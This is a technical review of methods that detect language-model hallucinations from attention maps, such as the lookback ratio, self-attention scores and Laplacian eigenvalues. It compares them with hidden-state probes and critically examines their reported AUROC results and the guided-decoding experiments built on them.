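# Attention patterns as signals of a language model's grounding and correctness, and how they hold up against hidden-state features

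## Attention maps, hidden states and how a detector reads them

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most current models descend from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The transformer's central component, attention, passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each attention unit, or head, gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can read these weights, and some researchers use them as evidence of whether an answer rests on the document the user supplied, and whether the answer or the reasoning behind it is right. This line of research took shape with *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a detector based on how much attention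 a model gives the supplied text relative to its own output.

Most earlier detectors use hidden states, the vectors that hold what the model has computed about each token, instead of attention maps. The model produces both in the same computation.

### One token through one layer

At every layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, this vector commonly contains 4,096 numbers. An attention head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to determine how much of each token's value goes into the head's output.

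The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. Vaswani and colleagues divide it by the square root of the vectors' length, d. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so long vectors would produce extreme scores. The next step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For the current token i and a token j at or before it:

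score: sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

weight: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where m runs from the first token to i

head output: rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

When the model processes a whole text at once, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero.

Suppose the text so far is "The bridge opened in" and the next token will be a year. The table shows how the row for "in" is calculated, using invented numbers. The queries and keys have length 64, so √d is 8. The values have only two entries to keep the sum short.

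| Token | Query · key | Score (÷ 8) | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 16 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | (0, 0) |
| bridge | 8 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | (4, 0) |
| opened | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | (0, 2) |
| in | −8 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.475, and each weight is its exponential divided by that sum. Adding the value vectors in these proportions gives an output of about (0.98, 0.21). Without the division by 8, "The" would have gotten more than 99.9% of the weight. Even with it, "The" gets most of the weight despite carrying little meaning, and such a token is called an attention sink. Its value vector is zero here, so that weight adds nothing to the output. A weight measures how much of a token's value vector goes into the output, which can differ a good deal from how much the token matters.

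Stacking the rows for all four tokens gives the head's attention map, a triangular table whose first row has a single entry, necessarily 1.

A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and its own attention map. Another learned matrix maps their combined outputs to the width of the hidden state, and the layer adds the result to the token's hidden state. A feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, then adds its own output. Leaving out some normalisation steps, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the layer as new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output.

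Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that an attention head does two separable jobs. The queries and keys determine which tokens information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what information moves. An attention map records only where the information came from. It can show that "in" drew on "bridge", but it contains no information about bridges. The hidden state of "in" may by then encode the bridge's name, the topic, the language and the likely year.

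The hidden states of all tokens entering a layer, together with the layer's learned matrices, determine every attention map in that layer, because queries and keys are computed from the hidden states. Any signal an attention detector uses is therefore also available from the hidden states in principle. Comparing the two kinds of detector tests which form of the information a small classifier can use more easily and which stays stable when conditions change.

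### From internal numbers to a score

That small classifier is a probe. Researchers train it on labelled examples of a model's internal quantities and leave the model fixed. The usual choice is logistic regression, which takes a feature vector x, computes z = w · x + b, and outputs p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a number between 0 and 1. Training picks w and b so that p is high for one class and low for the other. Suppose one entry of x is the share of a head's attention that falls on the supplied document, and its learned weight is 3. If that share drops by 0.2, z drops by 0.6, and the probe's odds for "supported" fall to about 55% of their previous value.

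Chuang and colleagues feed their probe 1,024 attention features per token, one for each of 32 heads in each of 32 layers. Their comparison probes use the hidden-state vector from a single layer, the 24th, 28th or 32nd. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) take one middle layer and compress its pooled vectors to 64 numbers before training in *FlashAttention with Statistics*.

Features must be pooled because a model produces them for every token, while a label usually applies to a span or a whole answer. Chuang and colleagues average the feature vectors over the span. Volodichev and colleagues compute the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each quantity over the answer's tokens. If a 50-token answer contains one invented date, and a feature falls from 0.8 to 0.3 on that token alone, the mean drops only from 0.80 to 0.79, while the minimum drops to 0.3. But a stray low value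 on a correct token also lowers the minimum, and long answers have more of these. When the spans aren't marked in advance, Chuang and colleagues use chunks of eight tokens and label a chunk as hallucinated if any part of it is.

The most common measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two unsupported answers, the positives, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to three supported answers. There are six ways to pair an unsupported answer with a supported one, and the unsupported answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if its scores are inaccurate as probabilities.

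AUROC also averages over all possible alarm thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate measures performance at a single threshold. The operator sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of good answers trigger an alarm, then counts the share of bad answers that do. Two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.9 can differ greatly on this measure. A detector that ranks 80% of the bad answers above every good one and scatters the rest at random among the good ones catches at least 80% of bad answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. At the same rate, the other detector catches none if it ranks a tenth of the good answers above every bad one and sorts everything else perfectly.

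The share of a detector's alarms that are wrong also depends on how common bad answers are. If 500 of 10,000 answers are bad, a detector that flags 40% of the bad answers and 1% of the good ones raises 200 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about a third of its alarms are wrong. Volodichev and colleagues report F1 for a related reason, namely that a deployed detector must label each answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are right and the share of bad answers that the detector catches. They pick the detector's threshold on separate validation data.

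A high score on either measure does not show that the probe found anything interesting inside the model. Volodichev and colleagues found that a plain word-frequency classifier, given only the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the unfiltered answers of HaluBench, one of their three benchmarks. They filtered the data before testing their probes.

### Grounding and correctness

The meaning of the labels matters as much as the measure. An output is grounded if the supplied context supports it. It is correct if it is true or, for a reasoning step, if the reasoning is valid. Grounding and correctness often coincide, but an output can have either property without the other.

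Suppose a user asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and supplies a leaflet that wrongly gives the year as 1931. The answer "1931" is grounded but false. If the leaflet instead covers only the bridge's steelwork and gives no date, the answer "1932" is true but ungrounded, because the model learned the year in training. A detector of contextual hallucination, meaning content that the context does not support, should pass the first answer and flag the second, while a detector of factual error should flag the first and pass the second.

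Chuang and colleagues study cases where the context contains the correct facts but the model still answers wrongly, so grounding and correctness largely coincide in their data. Volodichev and colleagues state that they assess support by the context, not general truth. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) trains an attention-based monitor on tasks with supplied context, then also tests it on questions that models answer purely from memory. Those questions come with no document, so a feature built to measure reliance on one no longer has its obvious interpretation, however well it scores.

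### Getting the maps out of a running model

Most software never stores attention maps, even though they appear as an intermediate step in the equations. The straightforward implementation computes the full map, writes it to memory and multiplies it by the values. FlashAttention, which *GatedFWA* (2025) describes as the default in modern language-model software, fuses these steps into one program on the graphics chip. It works through the map in small tiles, keeps a running maximum, total and output for each row, and discards each tile after use. The *Attention backends* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used model library presents the available implementations as different ways to do the same computation, and treats returning the attention weights as optional.

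The map is discarded because its size grows with the square of the text's length. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 4,000 tokens and two bytes per number, the full set of maps takes 32 × 32 × 4,000² × 2 bytes, or about 33 GB. The hidden states from the same run, at width 4,096, take 32 × 4,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 1 GB. At 40,000 tokens, the hidden states need ten times as much memory and the maps need a hundred times as much, roughly 3.3 TB.

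A detector rarely needs the full attention maps. While a model generates, each head computes one new row per token. At position 4,000, the newest rows of all 1,024 heads take up about 8 MB. A program can reduce them to a few numbers per head and then discard them. Bar-Shalom and colleagues monitored LLaMA-2-13B token by token and found that generation took 6 to 8% longer, including the slowdown from switching to the slower attention code. In the faster of their two versions, the detector itself accounted for 0.3 of the 2.6 milliseconds added per token. They timed a single question-answering example, so these figures may not hold for long documents.

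Volodichev and colleagues keep the fast FlashAttention code and compute the features inside it. The total weight on the prompt requires only one more running sum beyond those FlashAttention already keeps. The attention that a token *receives* is harder to compute because it is the sum of a column of the map, and a row's weights aren't final until the program reaches the end of that row. The program therefore has to compute every score twice. Computing the statistics behind five published detectors, across all heads and layers, added 16% to the processing time of Qwen3-8B at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it added about 170% at 2,000 tokens, because fixed software overhead dominates there. For one sample of 7,200 tokens, 785 of them in the response, the conventional method added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB of memory, while theirs added 53 milliseconds and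 23 MiB. Their code handles only finished answers and does not yet work token by token.

A third option is to run the fast code unchanged and recompute a few rows afterwards. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) does this for a robot-control model, rebuilding part of one layer's attention from saved hidden states. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) recomputes only the rows it needs in a model that reads images. With 3,328 image tokens, this cut peak memory from 34.59 to 16.01 GiB and halved the time.

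These methods don't work directly on a commercial model whose provider exposes no internals. Volodichev and colleagues instead run the context and the model's finished answer through a small open model, and apply the probe to this proxy. The attention weights then show how the proxy processed the answer, which may not match how the original model generated it.

### Layers with partial maps or none

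The account so far applies to models in which every head assigns weights over the whole text, but many recent models use other designs to save memory and time. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 model releases by their attention design. They found that 17 of the 27 releases from 2026 mixed different attention mechanisms, compared with none of the six from 2022 and 2023.

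Sliding-window layers restrict each row of the attention map to the most recent tokens. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five such layers for every global one in most sizes of the model. *AnchorCredit* (2026), which captured attention from every layer of the E4B version, lists 35 layers with a 512-token window and seven global ones. *ZGCM-1* (2026) uses a 128-token window in 27 of 32 layers. Once an answer runs past 128 tokens, those 27 layers put zero weight on the supplied document, whether or not the answer is grounded, although information from the document can still reach later tokens through the ones in between. An attention feature from a sliding-window layer therefore partly measures how far the current token is from the document.

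Grouped-query attention changes less. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how several query heads share one set of keys and values. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), 32 query heads share two such sets. The model stores far fewer keys and values, but each query head still produces its own row of attention weights, so a detector gets 32 maps per layer. The grouping mainly affects methods that match heads between models, because they can reorder heads only within a group.

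Linear-attention layers have no attention map to read because they combine all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, which they update at each step, instead of computing a weight for each token. Tan and colleagues found such layers in several of the strongest open models, always alongside layers that can still retrieve individual tokens.

| Model (2026) | Layers that can weigh the whole text | Other layers |
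|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | all | none |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 13 of 52 | window of 2,048 tokens |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7 of 42 | window of 512 tokens |
| ZGCM-1 | 5 of 32 | window of 128 tokens |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 10 of 70 | sliding window |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 in 4 | linear attention |
| Kimi K3 | 1 in 4 | linear attention |

A detector designed around the 1,024 full-length attention rows of LLaMA-2-7B could use only a fraction as many layers in most of these models, but all of them have hidden states at every layer.

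## The lookback ratio: how much a model attends to its context

Chuang and colleagues hypothesized that a model's hallucinations about a supplied document are related to how much it attends to the document compared with its own earlier output. They preferred attention weights to hidden states because a weight is easier to interpret, since it belongs to one token that is either in the context or in the answer. They built their detector on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model with the older design in which all 1,024 heads can attend to the whole text, and then transferred it to the 13-billion-parameter version.

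The lead author's later doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Chuang, 2026), includes the same experiments but makes a stronger claim. Chuang attributes such hallucinations to attention "failing to properly weight and integrate the contextual tokens". The experiments test only whether attention weights predict hallucinations, and the weights could do so even if the cause were elsewhere in the model.

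### Computing the ratio

When the model is about to produce token t of its answer, the newest row of a head's attention matrix has N weights on context tokens and t − 1 weights on the tokens generated so far.

context mean: C = (total weight on the context) / N

generated mean: G = (total weight on the generated tokens) / (t − 1)

lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

Suppose the context has four tokens with attention weights 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the model has generated two tokens with weights 0.25 and 0.15. The mean weight is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 for the context and 0.4 / 2 = 0.20 for the generated tokens, so the ratio is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20), or about 0.43. A ratio below 0.5 means that the average context token got less weight than the average generated token, which can happen even when, as here, most of the attention went to the context.

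Dividing by length matters because the answer keeps growing while the context doesn't. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all tokens puts 99% of it on a 1,000-token context after 10 generated tokens, but only 83% after 200. Its lookback ratio is 0.5 in both cases. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) uses the total weight without dividing by length, notes this downward drift, and proposes correcting for it by giving the probe the passage's share of the total length as an extra feature.

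The division doesn't remove the effect of length for every head, though. Because a row sums to one, the ratio depends only on the share s that goes to the context and on the two lengths:

ratio / (1 − ratio) = [s / (1 − s)] × [(t − 1) / N]

If a head always puts 60% of its weight on a 1,000-token context, its ratio rises from 0.015 after 10 generated tokens to 0.23 after 200. A head with a strong attention sink at the start of the prompt can behave like this, since the sink counts as context and takes a large share at every step. Matys and colleagues note that the ratio covers the entire prompt, including the system instructions and the question, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean the head is attending to the document.

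The second mean has nothing to average at the first generated token. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), which still uses the lookback ratio as a feature, sets that mean to zero, so the first ratio is exactly 1.

### The probe, the texts and the labels

The probe is a logistic regression that takes the 1,024 ratios, averaged over a span of text, and outputs the probability that the span is factual. It has 1,025 parameters (one weight per head plus a constant), compared with 4,097 for a probe on one layer's hidden state.

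For training data, Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and answer 2,655 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each question came with three documents, and the one containing the answer was always in the middle. The model picked the most likely token at every step and generated at most 256 tokens per response.

GPT-4o then read each response alongside the source document and a reference answer, decided whether the document supported the response, and copied out any unsupported phrases. It judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct.

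The paper does not use HaluEval, an existing dataset, because its hallucinated examples come from GPT-3.5 and its good ones from people. A probe could score well just by learning to tell human writing from GPT-3.5's. Having one model write all the examples avoids this.

The checks on GPT-4o's labels were small. The authors and their colleagues looked at 70 summaries from another news dataset, XSum, and agreed with GPT-4o on 68. Two paid raters also judged each summary, and 9 of the 210 total judgements went against GPT-4o. In a second check, on 50 question-answering examples, a majority of raters agreed with GPT-4o on 47. The raters saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, which probably raised agreement. The probe learns from the specific words GPT-4o marked, but the raters gave only a single yes or no per example, so the checks provide little evidence about whether GPT-4o marked the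 right words.

Chuang and colleagues cut the responses into training examples in two ways. With predefined spans, each phrase that GPT-4o marked is a hallucinated example, and the good examples are the text before the first marked phrase, the text after the last one, and responses with no marks. With sliding windows, every run of eight consecutive tokens is an example, and it counts as hallucinated if it contains any marked token.

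### Detection results

The table gives the AUROC of every detector. "Same task" is the average of a two-fold test, in which each half of the data is used once for training and once for testing. "New task" means training on answers and testing on summaries, or the reverse. The two entailment models use only the text to predict whether the document supports the response. Both build on DeBERTa-v3-base, a text model with 86 million parameters. Chuang and colleagues trained one on the same data as the probes. The other is a ready-made model from the company Vectara, trained on about 731,000 labelled examples.

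| Detector | Trained on → new task | Spans: training | Spans: same task | Spans: new task | Windows: training | Windows: same task | Windows: new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made entailment model | outside data → summaries | – | – | 0.766 | – | – | 0.571 |
| Ready-made entailment model | outside data → answers | – | – | 0.586 | – | – | 0.618 |
| Own entailment model | answers → summaries | – | – | 0.551 | – | – | 0.530 |
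| Own entailment model | summaries → answers | – | – | 0.710 | – | – | 0.649 |
| Hidden state, layer 32 | answers → summaries | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.561 |
| Hidden state, layer 32 | summaries → answers | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.970 | 0.948 | 0.594 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | answers → summaries | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | summaries → answers | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.972 | 0.952 | 0.588 |
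| Hidden state, layer 24 | answers → summaries | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.813 | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.583 |
| Hidden state, layer 24 | summaries → answers | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.583 |
| Lookback ratios | answers → summaries | 0.983 | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.883 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback ratios | summaries → answers | 0.977 | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.862 | 0.853 | 0.660 |

(The window scores for layer 24 are identical in both directions, which may be a copying error.)

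With predefined spans, the ratios and the hidden states perform about equally well. In transfer from answers to summaries, the ratios score 0.853 and the best hidden-state layer scores 0.836. From summaries to answers, layer 28 scores 0.847, layer 24 scores 0.830 and the ratios score 0.820. Layer 28 beats the ratios by 0.005 on average across the two directions. Every score comes from a single run, so gaps this small mean little. The results support the paper's claim that 1,024 ratios work about as well as a full hidden state, but not its claim that the ratios are consistently better on a new task.

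Sliding windows give a clearer result. On a new task, the ratios score 0.66 in both directions, while the hidden-state probes score between 0.56 and 0.59. To strengthen the hidden-state probes, Chuang and colleagues tried joining four layers into one input of 16,384 numbers, pooling all 32 layers, and using the output of the attention block instead of the full hidden state. The best of these attempts reached 0.607. They didn't tune the probes, all of which use the default penalty on large weights. That penalty restrains a probe less when its inputs are large numbers, so hidden-state probes might do better with a stronger penalty.

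Even the winning AUROC of 0.66 is low, since it means the detector puts about a third of the pairs in the wrong order. The same paper's entailment model, which uses only the text and not LLaMA's internals, reached 0.649 when trained on summaries and tested on answers, so in that direction the ratios add almost nothing beyond the text itself. When Matys and colleagues repeated the transfer from summaries to answers with their own prompts and data, the lookback probe scored between 0.51 and 0.52, barely above chance.

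The same-task scores for windows are harder to trust. The hidden-state probes score 0.95 to 0.97 on windows and only 0.83 to 0.92 on spans, even though a window can mix good and bad text and so should be harder to classify than a clean span. The likely reason is that neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens. If the two-fold test divided the windows at random instead of keeping each response together, most test windows had a near-copy in the training half. The paper doesn't specify which kind of split it used.

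In another experiment that supports this, Chuang and colleagues trained a lookback probe for the 13B model on about 2,500 separate questions from the Natural Questions training set, then tested it on the original questions. It scored 0.933 on predefined spans, slightly above the two-fold result for the 7B model, but only 0.637 on windows, where the 7B model's probe had scored 0.871. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and the documents supplied with the questions both differ.

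If overlap inflated the same-task scores, it would have helped the hidden-state probes most, because a hidden state contains much more information about the particular text than lookback ratios do. The hidden-state probes' fall from about 0.97 to 0.58 would then exaggerate how badly they transfer. The new-task scores don't have this problem, so the ratios' lead of 0.07 to 0.08 on them is the better estimate of their advantage.

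### Heads with positive and negative weights

The trained probe gives some heads a positive weight, so a higher lookback ratio on those heads raises the probability that the text is factual. It gives other heads a negative weight, so more attention from them to the model's own output raises that probability. For example, a made-up probe might use two heads, A with weight 3 and B with weight −2, and a constant of −1. On a supported phrase, A has a ratio of 0.6 and B has 0.2, so z = 1.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.4 and the probability is 0.60. On an invented phrase, both ratios are 0.3, so z = 0.9 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.7 and the probability is 0.33.

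To find out how many heads the detector needs, Chuang and colleagues ranked them by their weights and trained new probes on the top 10, 50 or 100. These are the new-task scores with predefined spans:

| Heads used | Answers → summaries: 10 | 50 | 100 | Summaries → answers: 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights of either sign | 0.712 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.792 | 0.803 | 0.811 |
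| Most positive | 0.651 | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.663 | 0.703 | 0.744 |
| Most negative | 0.595 | 0.675 | 0.744 | 0.664 | 0.702 | 0.730 |

All 1,024 heads together score 0.853 and 0.820. Using only a tenth of them lowers the score slightly, by 0.025 in one direction and 0.009 in the other, although *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) calls the need for every head the method's most important limitation. Finding the right hundred still requires training on all the heads first.

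Mixing the signs matters more than the number of heads, since fifty heads of both signs beat a hundred of either sign alone, in both directions. The length effect in the formula may be part of the reason. For a fixed share of attention, every head's ratio rises as the answer gets longer, and subtracting one head's ratio from another's cancels some of that rise. If both ratios in the made-up example rose by 0.1 later in the answer, z would change by only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for head A alone.

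The paper conjectures instead that the positive heads keep the answer tied to the context, while the negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written, which requires attention to the earlier output. The evidence is one answer in which the model invented the phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century". During that phrase, the ratios of the ten most positive heads were lower, especially in the top head, and those of the ten most negative heads were slightly higher.

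That pattern fits the conjecture, but it would also appear if the heads did quite different things, because the authors chose these heads for exactly this correlation. The sign of a head's weight also doesn't reliably show what the head does. Matys and colleagues found that attention features from different heads are strongly correlated, and a regression on correlated features can give one head a negative weight simply to correct for another. Testing the conjecture would mean changing what these heads do and checking whether the answers become less grounded or less consistent.

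The useful heads are spread through the model. Chuang and colleagues trained separate probes on blocks of four layers, with 128 heads each. Layers 13 to 16 and 17 to 20 did best, scoring about 0.81 when trained on answers and tested on summaries, and 0.78 in the other direction. The other six blocks scored between 0.64 and 0.76. No block matched the hundred heads with the largest weights, which can come from any layer.

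### Guided decoding

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to choose text while the model writes. The program samples eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, averages the lookback ratios over each one, keeps the candidate that the detector rates most likely to be factual, and repeats until the answer is complete. It compares continuations rather than single tokens because the model computes attention before it picks the next token, so the choice affects attention only in later steps.

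In one XSum example, the model's usual method produced a summary in which Beyoncé had earned "$100m", a figure that isn't in the article. With guided decoding, a candidate containing the same figure scored 0.05, and the program chose one about endorsement deals and a surprise album, which scored 0.94.

The probe in these tests was trained only on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries. GPT-4o judged the 1,000 XSum summaries, and answers to Natural Questions were scored by automatic matching against known answers. For MT-Bench, the authors scored the second turn of each conversation from 1 to 10, once for faithfulness to the earlier turn (on 50 general questions) and once for overall quality.

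| How the 7B model's text was chosen | XSum, % correct | Natural Questions, % correct | MT-Bench, faithfulness | MT-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token each time | 49.0 | 71.2 | 6.08 | 5.10 |
| Ready-made entailment model | 59.0 | 74.2 | 6.12 | 5.03 |
| Own entailment model | 44.1 | 72.5 | 5.72 | 4.99 |
| Hidden state, layer 32 | 48.3 | 73.9 | 5.49 | 4.91 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 | 5.71 | 5.06 |
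| Hidden state, layer 24 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 5.65 | 5.16 |
| Lookback ratios | 58.6 | 74.2 | 6.27 | 5.10 |

On XSum, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%, so the number with hallucinations fell from 510 to 414. If the two percentages are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 9.6-point gain. Sampling eight candidates can't explain it either, because using hidden-state probes to choose among candidates sampled the same way produced no gain. However, GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, so the probe may have partly learned GPT-4o's tendencies as a judge.

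Natural Questions avoids that problem because it is scored automatically, but the lookback ratios have little advantage there, gaining 3.0 points against 1.8 to 2.7 for the hidden-state probes. The differences on MT-Bench are small for a set of 50 questions.

The gain on XSum depends on the length of the candidates. The lookback score was 53.2% with 4-token candidates and 57.7% with 16-token candidates, while the ready-made entailment model reached 62.1% with 16-token candidates. On Natural Questions, the lookback scores stayed between 74.2% and 75.4%.

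Sampling eight candidates also takes about 20 to 30 seconds per example on the 7B model, and it can't help when all eight are wrong. The authors suggested changing the attention directly as a faster alternative. *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* does this with a trained classifier, which finds attention maps likely to lead to hallucinations so they can be altered during generation.

### From the 7B model to the 13B model

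LLaMA-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 heads, and none has an obvious counterpart among the 7B model's 1,024. To reuse the existing 7B probe on the 13B model, Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text, written by the 7B model, and recorded every head's average ratio for each example. They then fitted a linear regression that estimates each 7B ratio from all 1,600 of the 13B ratios. The probe can score these estimates, so the 13B model needs no new labels.

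| Trained on → tested on | Spans: 13B probe | Spans: 7B probe | Windows: 13B probe | Windows: 7B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers → summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Summaries → answers | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| Other answers → answers | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.637 | 0.624 |

The probe trained on the 7B model also works on the 13B model, with a loss of 0.06 to 0.13 on predefined spans. On windows it loses almost nothing, but the 13B model's own probe already does poorly there. That probe scores about 0.61 on a new task, which is closer to the 7B model's hidden-state probes than to the 7B model's lookback probe, which scores 0.66.

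For guided decoding, Chuang reports that the converted 7B probe raised the 13B model's XSum score from 52.9% to 56.1%, compared with 57.9% for a probe trained on the 13B model. That 3.2-point gain on 1,000 summaries is only about one and a half standard errors by the same rough calculation. The model scored 74.0% on Natural Questions without guidance. It scored 76.4% with a 7B probe trained on other questions but 73.7% with one trained on summaries, so changing both the model and the task removed the benefit.

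The two LLaMA models come from the same family, which probably makes their heads easier to match. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which comes from another company but also has 32 layers of 32 heads. For the token they examined, the lookback ratios of heads in the same position were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so a probe's weights for one model can't simply be reused at the same positions in the other.

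Chuang and colleagues attribute the transfer between models to the ratio being a higher-level feature, but they ran the experiment only for the ratios. To show that this gives the ratio an advantage over hidden states, they would have needed to do the same with hidden states, converting the 13B model's with a linear regression and testing a 7B hidden-state probe on the result.

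## Attention sinks, graphs and entropy as signs of error

The lookback ratio measures how the weight in each row of an attention map is split between the context and the answer. Other detectors use the weight a token gives itself, the weight it receives from later tokens, its links to the prompt, or how evenly it spreads its attention. Several of these need no supplied document, so researchers have tested them mostly on questions with known answers. In those tests a "hallucination" is a wrong answer, so the scores measure correctness more than grounding.

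An invented three-token map shows how some of these quantities relate:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights assigned by token 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Weights assigned by token 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Weights assigned by token 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sink score (column mean) | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Laplacian value (column mean − weight on itself) | −0.23 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Log of weight on itself | 0 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

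### Self-attention

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) introduced AttentionScore, which needs no training. For each head, it averages the natural logarithm of every token's weight on itself, then averages the result over the heads in a layer:

AttentionScore of one head = (1/T) Σᵢ ln aᵢᵢ

The example map gives (0 − 1.20 − 1.20) / 3 = −0.80. The sum of the logarithms is also the log of the map's determinant, because the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. Sriramanan and colleagues expected such summaries to differ between true and false answers because a model that writes a falsehood often gives the correct version in other samples.

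Later papers disagree about whether hallucinations have higher or lower scores. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) associates hallucinations with higher scores, while Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, say that the original finding was that hallucinations had lower scores.

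Measured performance also varies between papers. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B on five question sets, while the 2026 paper reports 0.66 to 0.77 on the same sets. Different amounts of randomness in generation and different judges may explain part of the gap. In both papers, a trained probe that received each head's score separately did much better, at 0.75 to 0.85. This could be because errors raise the score in some heads and lower it in others, so a plain average cancels much of the signal.

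### Laplacian values

Binkowski and colleagues (2025) treat the attention map as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as links. They suspected that hallucinations are related to bottlenecks in the flow of information, which a matrix called the graph Laplacian can help describe. Their version is L = D − A, where A is the attention map and D is a diagonal matrix whose entry dᵢᵢ is the mean weight that token i receives from itself and every later token.

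Their detector, LapEigvals, uses the eigenvalues of L, the numbers λ for which det(L − λI) = 0. Finding eigenvalues usually takes an expensive computation. But an attention map has only zeros above its diagonal, so L does too, and the determinant is just a product:

det(L − λI) = (L₁₁ − λ)(L₂₂ − λ) … (L_TT − λ)

This is zero exactly when λ equals one of the diagonal entries, so those entries are the eigenvalues:

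λᵢ = dᵢᵢ − aᵢᵢ

In the example, token 2 gets 0.3 from itself and 0.1 from token 3, a mean of 0.20, so its eigenvalue is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. Each eigenvalue depends on only one column of the map, so despite the graph language, it contains nothing about longer paths between tokens. Methods that first make the map symmetric, such as the spectral tests of proofs, can't calculate eigenvalues from single columns this way.

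LapEigvals keeps the largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer, up to 100 per head, compresses them to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested it on three models and six question sets, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Probe input | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuAD v2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
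| Mean log self-attention per head | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Largest self-attention weights | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| Largest Laplacian values | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |

LapEigvals was best in 14 of 18 cases across the three models. A simpler self-attention feature beat it on TruthfulQA with every model, and on NQ-Open with Llama-3.2-3B by 0.001. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions and each score comes from a single training run, so these exceptions may be noise.

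### Linking the response to the prompt

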